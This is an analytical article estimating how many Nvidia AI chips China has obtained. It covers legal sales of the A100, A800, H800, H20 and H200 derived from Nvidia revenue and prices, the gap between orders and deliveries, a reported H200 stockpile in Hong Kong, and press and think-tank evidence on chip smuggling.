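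Dividing by the price of a bare chip can cause the opposite error, an overcount, because Nvidia's compute revenue includes the price of other components when it sells complete servers. Nvidia sold some chips on their own and some in complete servers. One estimate from 2023 put servers packaged by Nvidia at 20 percent of its data-centre revenue, which would make the non-chip parts less than 10 percent. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to cover this rather than modelling it in detail.

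The choice of price matters most for the H800. Reuters reported a price of 2 million yuan, about $280,000, for a server with eight H800s, or $35,000 per chip. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $35,000, close to its range for the H100, and values the chips at $30,000 each in its database. At that price, its count of 116,000 H800s comes to about $3.5 billion. The same amount would buy about 100,000 chips at $35,000 each, or about 138,000 if $35,000 is a server price and the 38 percent server premium is removed.

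One article gave "street" prices of up to $69,000 for an H800, which would cut the count to about 51,000. Epoch AI rightly dismisses the top of that range as unrepresentative. A street price can include a middleman's markup, which isn't part of Nvidia's revenue.

### The counts and their ranges

ChinaTalk's figures for the three chips made for China exactly equal the sums of the quarterly medians that Epoch AI produced on 28 January 2026. The two sources therefore give a single estimate, and their agreement is not evidence that it is accurate.

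| Chip | Chips sold to China | Outer range | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | none published | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 93,000 to 158,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 94,000 to 144,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 1.18 to 1.89 million | 224,000 |
| Total | 1.93 million | | 441,000 |

The low end of each outer range is the sum of Epoch AI's 5th percentiles for every quarter, and the high end is the sum of its 95th percentiles. As with ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips, this gives a true 90% interval only if the errors in different quarters are fully correlated. For these chips, they are close to fully correlated. If Epoch AI has the price of an H20 wrong, the error is probably in the same direction every quarter, so the errors would cancel only a little.

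ChinaTalk estimates all legal purchases of foreign AI chips at between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e. That range includes about 22,000 H100e of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor.

The H800 makes up 6 percent of the chips in the table but 26 percent of the computing power. It is the only chip in the table that matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so the H800s are more useful for training a large model than the 121,000 A800s.

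### Why the A100 is harder to count

Nvidia made the H20 for China, so an analyst can attribute H20 revenue to China without knowing who the buyers were. For the A100, the analyst has to multiply worldwide sales by China's share, which Nvidia never published for that chip.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 589,000 A100s worldwide between the end of January and September 2022, just before the controls. In its separate methodology for chip ownership, Epoch AI judges that Chinese customers probably bought 10 to 20 percent of A100s before the controls, or 59,000 to 118,000 chips over those months. A higher estimate of about 147,000, a quarter of the total, is also defensible because China accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the controls, according to Fortune (2024).

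ChinaTalk's 198,000 would be 34 percent of the A100s that Epoch AI counts through October 2022, which is hard to reconcile with either source. A longer sales period could explain the high figure, since ChinaTalk describes its number as covering sales from the A100's launch in 2020. If China bought 20 percent of all A100s, Nvidia would have had to sell nearly a million worldwide by October 2022, about 400,000 of them before Epoch AI's series begins. That is possible, but the Epoch AI data that ChinaTalk cites doesn't include those earlier sales.

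The A100 also seems to explain the whole gap of 41,000 H100e between Epoch AI's total and ChinaTalk's higher one. Epoch AI's median for all the Nvidia computing power that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, of which the A800s, H800s and H20s account for 378,000. The remaining 22,000 H100e would be about 70,000 A100s, well within the range of 10 to 20 percent. This subtraction is rough, since 400,000 is a round number and medians don't add up exactly.

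An estimate of roughly 60,000 to 120,000 A100s bought since the start of 2022 is better supported than 198,000. The higher figure may be about right for all the A100s China ever bought, though it is unclear how ChinaTalk arrived at it. The choice of estimate changes the legal total by at most 10 percent.

ChinaTalk has more confidence in the estimates for the later chips because Nvidia designed them for China. This is a good argument for the H20 but a weaker one for the A800 and H800. Nvidia has apparently never published revenue for either of those, so Epoch AI inferred it from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales. That share was 19 percent while the two chips were legal, so Epoch AI attributed about 20 percent of Nvidia's AI chip revenue to them. The A800 and H800 counts therefore depend on an estimate of what Chinese customers spent, as the A100 count does. Epoch AI is also unsure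 whether Nvidia sold these two models only in China.

Epoch AI then had to divide the money between the A800, which cost about $12,000, and the H800, which cost about $30,000. A billion dollars buys 83,000 A800s or 33,000 H800s. The difference is much smaller in H100-equivalents, 26,000 against 33,000, because the H800 is about three times as fast. An error in the split would therefore affect the estimated number of chips far more than the estimated computing power.

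### Eighteen billion dollars of H20s

The H20 count is easy to reproduce from a few public numbers. Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, which covers nearly all of the H20's first year on sale. Epoch AI attributes about 13 percent of that, or $13.3 billion, to the H20. It puts the chip's 2024 price between $10,000 and $15,000, with a geometric mean of about $12,200, which implies 1.09 million chips. Adding the 404,000 from the quarter ending in April 2025 gives 1.49 million chips for $17.9 billion, an average of about $12,000 each. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation gives 1,495,352.

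The conversion to H100-equivalents (H100e) uses the chips' specifications. An H20 performs up to 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China*, and an H100 about 1,979 trillion. Each H20 therefore counts as 0.15 H100e, and China's H20s come to 224,000 H100e.

If the revenue is right but the price is wrong, the count moves in the opposite direction:

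| Average price of an H20 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $9,600 (20% lower) | 1.87 million | 280,000 |
| $12,000 | 1.50 million | 224,000 |
| $14,400 (20% higher) | 1.25 million | 186,000 |

Because the estimate divides by price, a price 20 percent lower adds 25 percent to the count, while a price 20 percent higher removes only 17 percent. Across that range of prices, the legal total in the earlier table would run from about 403,000 to 497,000 H100e, a spread that covers much of ChinaTalk's range for legal purchases.

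The 13 percent share is a bigger concern than the price. For 2024, Epoch AI used China's share of Nvidia's total revenue, based on billing location. Applying that share to compute revenue assumes that Chinese customers bought the same mix of products as Nvidia's customers overall, which is a weak assumption. The disclosed $4.6 billion provides some support for the figure, because it was also about 13 percent of compute revenue in its quarter.

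That disclosure also allows a check using the other version of the regional table. In the quarter to April 2025, H20s made up 47 percent of the $9.7 billion Nvidia earned from companies headquartered in China. The same share of the $25.0 billion for fiscal 2025 would be $11.9 billion, enough for about 970,000 H20s instead of 1.09 million. One quarter is weak evidence for a whole year, especially a quarter when DeepSeek's success had set off a rush of orders, but the two estimates differ by only 11 percent.

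### What analysts counted

Analysts' figures for H20 shipments in 2024 are close to Epoch AI's figure of 963,000. In July 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s that year at $12,000 to $13,000 each, according to a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times (2024). Morgan Stanley analysts agreed that Nvidia was by then shipping the chip in volume. The following February, Fortune (2025) cited a Reuters report in which unnamed analysts put 2024 shipments at about 1 million. A few weeks later, another Reuters report, *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* (Mo, Pan and colleagues, 2025), repeated that figure and put revenue at more than $12 billion.

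These four confirmations are not all independent. The analysts' estimate of early 2025 has the same two round numbers as SemiAnalysis's forecast of the previous summer, and may simply repeat it. Epoch AI drew on these press reports for its price range. Nvidia's revenue is independent evidence. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H20s in 2024, they would have cost about $24 billion at the reported prices, much more than the $17.1 billion that it billed to China for all its products in fiscal 2025.

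The market research firm IDC estimated that 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, which seems to conflict with Epoch AI's figure of only 533,000 H20s for that year. IDC's estimate was 55 percent of a market of 4 million, as Tom's Hardware reported from Reuters.

The cards IDC counted cannot all be H20s. At $11,400 each, 2.2 million H20s would have cost $25 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from all customers headquartered in China was $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which covers nearly the same months. IDC probably also counted cheaper cards, such as those that companies use for lighter AI work, and may have counted cards that distributors had bought earlier. Its figure is useful for comparing Nvidia's market share with Huawei's. Multiplying it by 0.15 to get H100-equivalents would be a guess about which cards it includes, and multiplying it by 1 would be a worse guess.

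### Orders that never arrived

The best outside evidence for A800 sales is an order reported in August 2023. Reuters (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, four of China's largest internet companies, had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery that year. They had also ordered $4 billion of Nvidia processors for delivery in 2024.

Epoch AI's median estimate of A800 sales to all buyers in 2023 is 93,000, slightly fewer than these four companies reportedly ordered. This is most likely because the reported deal works out at $10,000 a chip, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range. At that price, Epoch AI's estimate of A800 revenue in 2023 would correspond to about 112,000 chips. The true number may well be above the median, but even 20 percent more A800s would add less than 8,000 H100e to China's holding. The report gave no separate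 number for the H800, so it doesn't show how many of those Nvidia sold.

The other $4 billion in orders may not have been delivered, so counting it could overstate China's holdings. Internet and cloud companies often order many months ahead, Nvidia told the Chinese financial news service Yicai in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*. Washington published its new rules on 17 October 2023 with a month's notice, but on 23 October it told Nvidia to stop exporting the affected chips immediately, according to TechNode (2023). Nvidia had finished its Chinese deliveries for 2023 and was trying to bring forward some of the next year's before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lim (2023) in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*. By then Chinese orders for 2024 exceeded $5 billion, and the immediate stop put them at risk.

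At $30,000 each, $4 billion would have bought about 133,000 H800s. An analyst who treated the August report as a record of purchases could have more than doubled their estimate of China's H800s by counting chips that Nvidia was no longer allowed to send.

The same thing happened with the H20 in 2025, on a larger scale. Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to two people with direct knowledge cited by The Information and reported in The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. At $11,400 each, that would be 1.4 million chips. Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April, when the licence requirement took effect. Counting orders would therefore have given about three and a half times as many chips as Nvidia delivered that quarter.

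Nvidia's revenue is a better starting point because the company records it on delivery. But the first customer may be a server maker that needs weeks or months to build and deliver the machines. This lag can shift chips from one quarter to the next, but it no longer matters for A800s or H800s, which Nvidia shipped more than three years ago.

### No H800s in 2024

Some later accounts put H800 sales in the wrong year. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, wrote that Nvidia had legally delivered roughly one million GPUs to China in 2024, most of them "H800 and H20 GPUs". The total is fine, but it should not include H800s. Nvidia had to stop shipping that chip in October 2023, after what the Institute for Progress (IFP) counts as nearly seven months on the market. Epoch AI's own database has no H800 sales after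 the last quarter of 2023, and its figure for that quarter represents sales in October, at the end of a fiscal quarter.

Chinese distributors may have kept selling H800s from stock in 2024. Those chips had already entered the country and belong in the 2023 count, so including the 2024 sales would count them twice.

The mistake matters because the H800 is much faster than the H20. A million H20s are worth 150,000 H100e. If half of them were H800s instead, the total would be 575,000 H100e, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all of China's legal Nvidia purchases since 2020.

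### Sold to Chinese firms, installed elsewhere

These counts all measure sales, and a chip sold to a Chinese company may be outside China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts chips by where the owner is based and does not try to locate the chips, though it says most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China.

The judgement is easy to accept for the H20. A Chinese company that wanted computing power in Malaysia or Singapore could rent far better chips there, so it had little reason to send H20s abroad. The known exception is a sale of about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China, in the last quarter Nvidia sold the chip. Epoch AI leaves these chips in its Chinese total for simplicity. They would number about 44,000, or 3 percent of the count.

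A100s are more likely to be outside China, because until October 2022 Chinese companies could install them in any country, and those with users abroad had good reason to put some near those users. Nobody has published an estimate of how many are abroad. If a fifth of ChinaTalk's 198,000 were, China's holding would shrink by about 12,000 H100e.

In October 2026 Epoch AI introduced an explorer that uses customs records to estimate directly where AI chips have gone. It found that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That share includes the chips China makes itself, so it can't be used to check a count of H20s.

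## Legal sales since the April 2025 restriction on the H20

Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, nearly all of them before the United States began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025. Its accounts contain more information about the H20 after that date than before, because once sales stopped, Nvidia had to tell investors how much it had lost on unsold stock, whether it had received any licences, and how much it had earned under them.

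### What the $4.5 billion charge covered

In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 "excess inventory and purchase obligations". This covered finished chips and parts it already owned, as well as its commitments to buy more from suppliers. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, some products can take more than a year to manufacture, so the company sometimes places non-cancellable orders before it knows how many chips it will sell.

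The $4.5 billion charge reflects what the stock cost Nvidia, so dividing it by the selling price would undercount the chips. Nvidia doesn't publish the cost of an H20, but across all its products in fiscal 2025, the cost of goods was a quarter of revenue. At that ratio, an H20 that sold for $11,400 would have cost $2,850 to make, and the charge would cover about 1.6 million chips. The H20 was probably less profitable than average, because it had a lot of expensive memory and sold for much less than an H100. If it cost half its selling price, the charge would cover about 790,000 chips.

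Reported orders provide a rough check. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in early 2025, and Nvidia delivered $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to April. The remaining $11.4 billion would have bought about a million chips. If the charge covered exactly those chips, each cost Nvidia $4,500, or 39 percent of its price, which is plausible. A million more H20s would have added about a third to the total computing power of the Nvidia chips China had bought legally.

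The charge sets only a loose limit on how many chips failed to reach China. Some of the money was for components that may never have become H20s. But the charge would leave out parts that Nvidia could use in other products, because those were not excess. Nvidia can also still sell chips it has written down, and it did sell some H20s to a customer outside China.

### H20 revenue after the restriction

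In August 2025, the US government granted licences for some H20 sales. Nvidia's filings report the resulting revenue, though the figure for the quarter to January 2026 has to be calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter ending | H20 revenue from China | Chips at $11,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 404,000 |
| July 2025 | none | 0 |
| October 2025 | about $50 million | about 4,400 |
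| January 2026 | about $10 million | about 900 |
| April 2026 | none | 0 |

In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia needed a licence but did not yet have one. Nvidia (2025) reported about $50 million in revenue under the new licences by late October, and its annual report three months later gave a total of about $60 million. Both figures are rounded, so the $10 million difference is imprecise. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips, including H20s, to China.

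Sixty million dollars would buy about 5,300 H20s, or 800 H100e. This is less than half a percent of the H20s sold before the restriction, so even a large error in the price would hardly affect the estimate of China's holding.

In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that H20 sales to China could reach $5 billion, or about 440,000 chips, in the quarter ending in October if political obstacles eased. Actual sales were about 1 percent of that because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20. Counting the $5 billion in advance would have added 66,000 H100e to the estimate of China's holding, raising the legal total by 15 percent.

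### The first H200 licences

President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China, and the first licences followed in February 2026, for what Nvidia called "small amounts" to specific customers there. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia must bring them to the United States for inspection before sending them to customers in China. The US government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive in the United States.

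By July 2026 Nvidia had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. The tariff therefore reduces Nvidia's profit, but an analyst doesn't need to subtract it from revenue before dividing by the price of a chip.

Nvidia said in its report on the quarter to April 2026 that it had earned no revenue under the H200 programme and did not know whether China would allow any imports. It also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of the fiscal year for excess H200 inventory and purchase obligations. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

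Deliveries then picked up. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the two companies had received 10,000 H200s each by August. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, disclosed the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, and said Nvidia had stopped shipping and had left further sales out of its forecast.

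Reuters reported that Kress gave no reason for the halt. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) described the new management as more cautious about business in China than Huang was. The $2.4 billion figure comes from Kress's remarks on the earnings call because the quarterly report is overdue.

The H200 also shows why a write-down is a poor measure of lost sales. Nvidia took the $0.4 billion charge because demand had weakened, then sold six times that amount in one quarter. The charge is at cost and the sales are at the selling price, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Nvidia clearly did not know in the spring how many H200s China would accept by the autumn.

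### How many H200s the revenue implies

Nvidia hasn't disclosed how many H200s it sold to China. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, the range Epoch AI uses for the H800, $2.4 billion would buy between 69,000 and 96,000 chips. Sales in the quarter to July were less than $0.9 billion, or at most 36,000 chips at the lower price. Total licensed sales by late October were therefore probably between 69,000 and 132,000 H200s. The number could be lower if much of the revenue was for complete servers.

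Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, an article in the newsletter The Substrate, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the December 2025 decision. He published this on 11 November, six days before Kress disclosed the $2.4 billion, so he could not have based it on that figure. His estimate fits press reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November, since four such deliveries would make 40,000.

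If those 40,000 chips accounted for all of the $2.4 billion, Nvidia would have charged $60,000 for each. Prices inside China make this more plausible. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a republished Reuters report, cites a source who put the asking price for an eight-chip H200 server at more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, or about $112,000 per chip. But this is a price on the unofficial market, and Nvidia, which could not pass on a 25 percent tariff in July, is unlikely to have doubled its own price by October.

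A better explanation is that many of the chips Nvidia sold had not entered the mainland. Nvidia includes Hong Kong when it reports revenue from China, while Grunewald counts only the mainland. Both figures could be right if Chinese customers were holding about 30,000 to 90,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

### The reported stockpile in Hong Kong

The same Reuters report gives a much larger number for Hong Kong, where two people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 H200s were waiting for Beijing to approve their import. Since China's holding includes chips in Hong Kong, the stockpile would add about 600,000 H100e, more than all of China's earlier legal purchases of Nvidia chips combined.

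This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Even at $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would have cost $15 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China come to at most $3.3 billion. Perhaps Nvidia still owns most of the chips and so has not recorded a sale. Valued at a quarter of a $30,000 selling price, all 600,000 would account for $4.5 billion of inventory. Nvidia's total inventory was $25.8 billion in April 2026, so it could have included them. Server makers could also own some, and Nvidia might have recorded those sales under another region.

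The stockpile is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that the US government had licensed only "small amounts". However, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* also says that most licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong and that the city cannot power them.

Two anonymous sources are not enough to justify more than doubling the estimate of China's legal holding when Nvidia's accounts suggest a much smaller number. The 600,000 chips are better listed separately until Nvidia or a government confirms them. Even if they all exist, they add no usable computing power while in storage.

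### A licence, an order, a shipment and an import

After the United States approved H200 sales, Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Grunewald's estimate of the number that have entered mainland China is about 2 percent of that. The published H200 numbers differ so much largely because they count chips at different stages of a sale.

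| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies for 2026 | more than 2 million |
| Allowed under US licences | up to about 1 million |
| Reportedly in Hong Kong | about 600,000 |
| Likely to receive Chinese approval | possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Sold under licence, inferred from revenue | about 69,000 to 132,000 |
| Imported into the mainland | about 40,000 |

As with the H20, orders can far exceed deliveries, and buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to order more than they need.

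A licence sets the maximum that Nvidia may export to a customer. James reported that Washington approved ten Chinese companies for up to 100,000 chips each. The limit of about 1 million in the table assumes that every company received the full allowance. Neither Nvidia nor its customers have to use a licence, and by July Nvidia had made only a fraction of the shipments allowed.

Shipped chips have left the seller but may not have reached the buyer's data centre. An H200 counts as shipped while it is on its way from Taiwan to an American inspection site, or while it is in a Hong Kong warehouse. Nvidia's revenue is the best evidence of shipments, but it can miss chips that Nvidia has moved and not yet sold.

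Importing an H200 into the mainland also requires permission from Beijing. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for running the models. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had entered through intermediaries and indirect routes, so even a complete list of official approvals would miss some imports.

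Prices support the view that few H200s have crossed the border. One of Reuters' sources said the asking price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. That increase would be surprising if hundreds of thousands of the chips had come in from Hong Kong. Scarce legal supply also gave Chinese buyers more reason to look for smuggled chips.

If the figure of 40,000 is right, H200 sales have increased the mainland's legal stock by 40,000 H100e, or about 9 percent. That equals the arithmetic performance of 267,000 H20s and is about fifty times what China gained from H20 sales after April 2025.

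Chinese companies have placed even larger orders for a weaker Nvidia product. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export limits, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly double what Nvidia earned from all its H20 sales. After what happened to the H20 and H200 orders, it would be unwise to count any of these cards without evidence of delivery.

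## Reporting on chip sellers in China and the first smuggling estimates

Chinese law doesn't forbid trade in chips the United States restricts, so many people who sell smuggled chips advertise them online and talk to reporters. Journalists have counted sellers, asked about prices and collected details of orders, but none of the main investigations produced a total for a whole year. Researchers writing for the think tank CNAS produced one of the first annual totals by multiplying the number of sellers by a rough estimate of what each one sold.

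### From handfuls of A100s to orders worth $100 million

In June 2023 Reuters spoke to 10 vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China, including two in a Shenzhen electronics mall. The vendors said they could easily get small numbers of A100s, and the two in the mall asked $20,000 per chip, double the usual price. Only one of the 10 could supply H100s. Some vendors warned that refurbished chips were being passed off as A100s. One electronics website listed some 40 sellers of A100s, according to the Reuters report, which Inquirer Business republished as *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). The purchases it described were small. A start-up wanted two to four cards, and a university department had bought four. Reuters could not estimate the overall volume.

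A year later the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, and contacted 25 of them. Some offered servers with eight high-end chips for about $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024), and buyers could usually get their chips within weeks. One student earned $600 by carrying six chips through Singapore customs. Many sellers handled only dozens of chips a month, which Semafor judged to be enough for start-ups and small research institutions but not for a large technology company.

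The New York Times reported larger deals in August 2024. Its reporters identified nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them, according to Epoch AI. In *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, Swanson and Fu quoted one vendor who said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another business owner said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photos and a message to his supplier arranging an April delivery for $103 million. The reporters still described the scale of the trade as unclear.

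The Information published its own investigation the same month, Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, based on procurement documents and interviews with eight smugglers, among others. It reported that an appliance company in eastern China had ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,400 chips, for $120 million. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia came to inspect them. An inspection could therefore have recorded all 2,400 chips as being in Malaysia, although they later went to China.

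Press reports also mention a single deal for 4,800 chips. Together, these three orders total about 9,200 chips, still few compared with the 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold legally. The evidence for them is mostly what sellers told and showed reporters, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate how much they can supply.

The counts of 40, 70 and nearly 100 sellers cannot be added together, because the reporters probably found many of the same shops. They are also poor evidence that the number of sellers grew, since each outlet searched differently and the Reuters figure covers only A100s on one website.

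### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring, according to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025). The newspaper based this figure on sales contracts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). It also used company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

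Contracts are better evidence than a seller's estimate of his own business, because a buyer has agreed to them. They can still overstate deliveries if some orders are never filled. But the Financial Times presumably saw only some of the contracts signed in those months, so the true total could be well above $1 billion.

Converting the money into chips requires assuming which models the buyers chose. A ready-built rack with eight B200s cost about $489,000, or $61,000 per chip. If buyers spent the whole $1 billion on B200s, they got about 16,400 chips, or 41,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that B200s made up 55 percent of the chips and cheaper models the rest, which gives about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. That is almost half again as many chips but only 7 percent more computing power, because the more expensive chips are also faster.

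One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of the sales. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, about $42,000, that would be 9,600 chips in three months, or 3,200 a month. Nearly 90 sellers would each have to sell three dozen chips a month to match that. If a few firms of this size handle most of the trade, counting shops in Shenzhen reveals little about how many chips enter China.

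### What a price premium can and cannot show

Reporters have collected prices more consistently than quantities. In March 2025, for example, the Wall Street Journal found that an eight-chip H200 server typically sold for around $250,000 in China and that a Blackwell server could cost more than $600,000, as summarized in WorldECR's *WSJ* (2025). Some traders said they could deliver dozens of H200 servers immediately or up to hundreds in about a month.

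| Date | What the price covers | Price in China | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| April 2024 | Servers with more than 2,000 advanced chips | $103 million | about $50,000 |
| July 2024 | Server with eight high-end chips | about $300,000 | about $37,500 |
| March 2025 | Server with eight H200s | about $250,000 | about $31,000 |
| March 2025 | Server with eight Blackwells | more than $600,000 | more than $75,000 |
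| Mid-2025 | Rack with eight B200s | about $489,000 | about $61,000 |
| October 2026 | Server with eight H200s | more than 6 million yuan | about $112,000 |

Researchers need to know the premium, the amount by which a chip's price in China exceeds its price elsewhere, to convert the value of a deal into a number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the 2,000 chips in the $103 million deal would cost about $50 million at the manufacturer's prices, or $25,000 each. Ignoring the premium and dividing $103 million by $25,000 would give about 4,100 chips, about twice as many as the seller said he had shipped.

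A premium also gives some idea of what smuggling costs. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated that buying through shell companies would reduce the computing power a buyer got per dollar by 20 percent, equivalent to a 25 percent higher price. Later press reports implied a median premium of about 30 percent, which suggests that many smugglers worked on fairly thin margins. Even a thin margin on a $100 million order is a lot of money, however. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reported that brokers' messages from 2024 described profits of millions of dollars per order.

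The premium does not show how many chips are being sold. The price could rise by the same amount whether smugglers bring in 5,000 chips and buyers want 10,000, or smugglers bring in 100,000 and buyers want 200,000. A falling premium can mean that more chips are arriving or that fewer people want them. In 2023 an analyst told Reuters that premiums could collapse once many Chinese AI start-ups left the market, with no increase in smuggling.

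Rental prices are also weak evidence of smuggling. In September 2024 the Financial Times found that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The lower price is good evidence that A100s were not scarce in China relative to demand, but Chinese companies had bought many of them legally before October 2022.

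H200 server prices in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, but the reason is also unclear. Investigations in several countries may have made smuggling harder. Demand may also have grown, and H200s may have become more expensive outside China too, in which case the premium rose by less than the price.

Some buyers paid much less shortly before the increase. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutions in China bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, according to government records analysed by C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington. These purchases confirm that restricted chips were still available, but they can't be used to estimate the total, because many Chinese procurement documents leave out the details of AI chips and private companies don't have to publish theirs.

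### How 132 listings became 100,000 chips

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist (2025) supplemented press reports with their own search for sellers. They ran automated searches for H100s and H200s on the large shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, and on Baidu Tieba, a forum that people also use as an informal marketplace. After checking each result by hand, they were left with 132 listings in China, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards.

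Some sellers on Baidu Tieba gave the size of their stock, with an average of about 1,200 chips for those who sold servers and 400 for those who sold cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives the paper's implied stock of around 100,000 chips in December 2024:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

The calculation depends on a small number of unverified claims. Sellers on the other two sites gave no stock figures, so it assumes they held as much stock as the Baidu sellers claimed. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and expect at least some listings were fake or for counterfeit goods. They also think the search missed larger sales, because big buyers would get a better price by negotiating directly with suppliers.

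Duplicate listings are another likely problem. According to the paper, the search found around 70 sellers, with nearly two listings each on average. If each seller had one stock and advertised it about twice, the implied total would fall to roughly 52,000 chips. The same chips could also appear under several sellers' names, because a broker can advertise a supplier's stock without owning it. One vendor in Shenzhen told the New York Times that he could order chips for delivery in two weeks, which suggests he didn't keep them in his shop.

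The total is also implausibly high for unsold stock. At $37,500 each, 100,000 H100s would have cost $3.75 billion, a lot for small traders to have tied up in goods that lose value every year. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for smuggling in 2024 is about 140,000 chips, so more than two thirds of a year's supply would have been waiting for a buyer. The search is good evidence that restricted chips were easy to find, which is the main use the authors suggest for it, but poor evidence of how many there were.

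A Chinese start-up founder separately told the Financial Times in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. This matches the figure from the listings, but the founder was guessing too, so the agreement adds little evidence.

Repair volumes give a rough sense of how many chips are in use. At least a dozen companies in Shenzhen repair restricted Nvidia chips, including one that handles up to 500 a month and another up to 200, according to The Decoder, citing Reuters. Those two alone could repair 8,400 chips a year. Fist and Grunewald estimated in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that about 5 percent of A100s in data centres fail each year. At that rate, 8,400 repairs would imply about 168,000 chips in use.

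But China's legally bought A100s could account for much of this repair work. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 198,000 of them, so a 5 percent annual failure rate would mean 9,900 failures a year. The H100s that these shops repair are better evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia never sold that model to China legally, but the report doesn't separate the two models. The failure rate is also very uncertain. Fist and Grunewald cite a study of an older supercomputer that implies a rate of 28 percent, which would reduce the estimate from 168,000 chips to 30,000.

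### The forecasts of October 2023

Before most of this reporting appeared, Grunewald and Aird had forecast chip smuggling in a paper published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They estimated that hundreds of restricted chips would enter China in 2023, with a 95% interval from 25 to 5,000. They also estimated how many chips smugglers could bring in during 2025 if they tried to operate on a large scale, with a central figure of 5,500 and an interval from 150 to 200,000.

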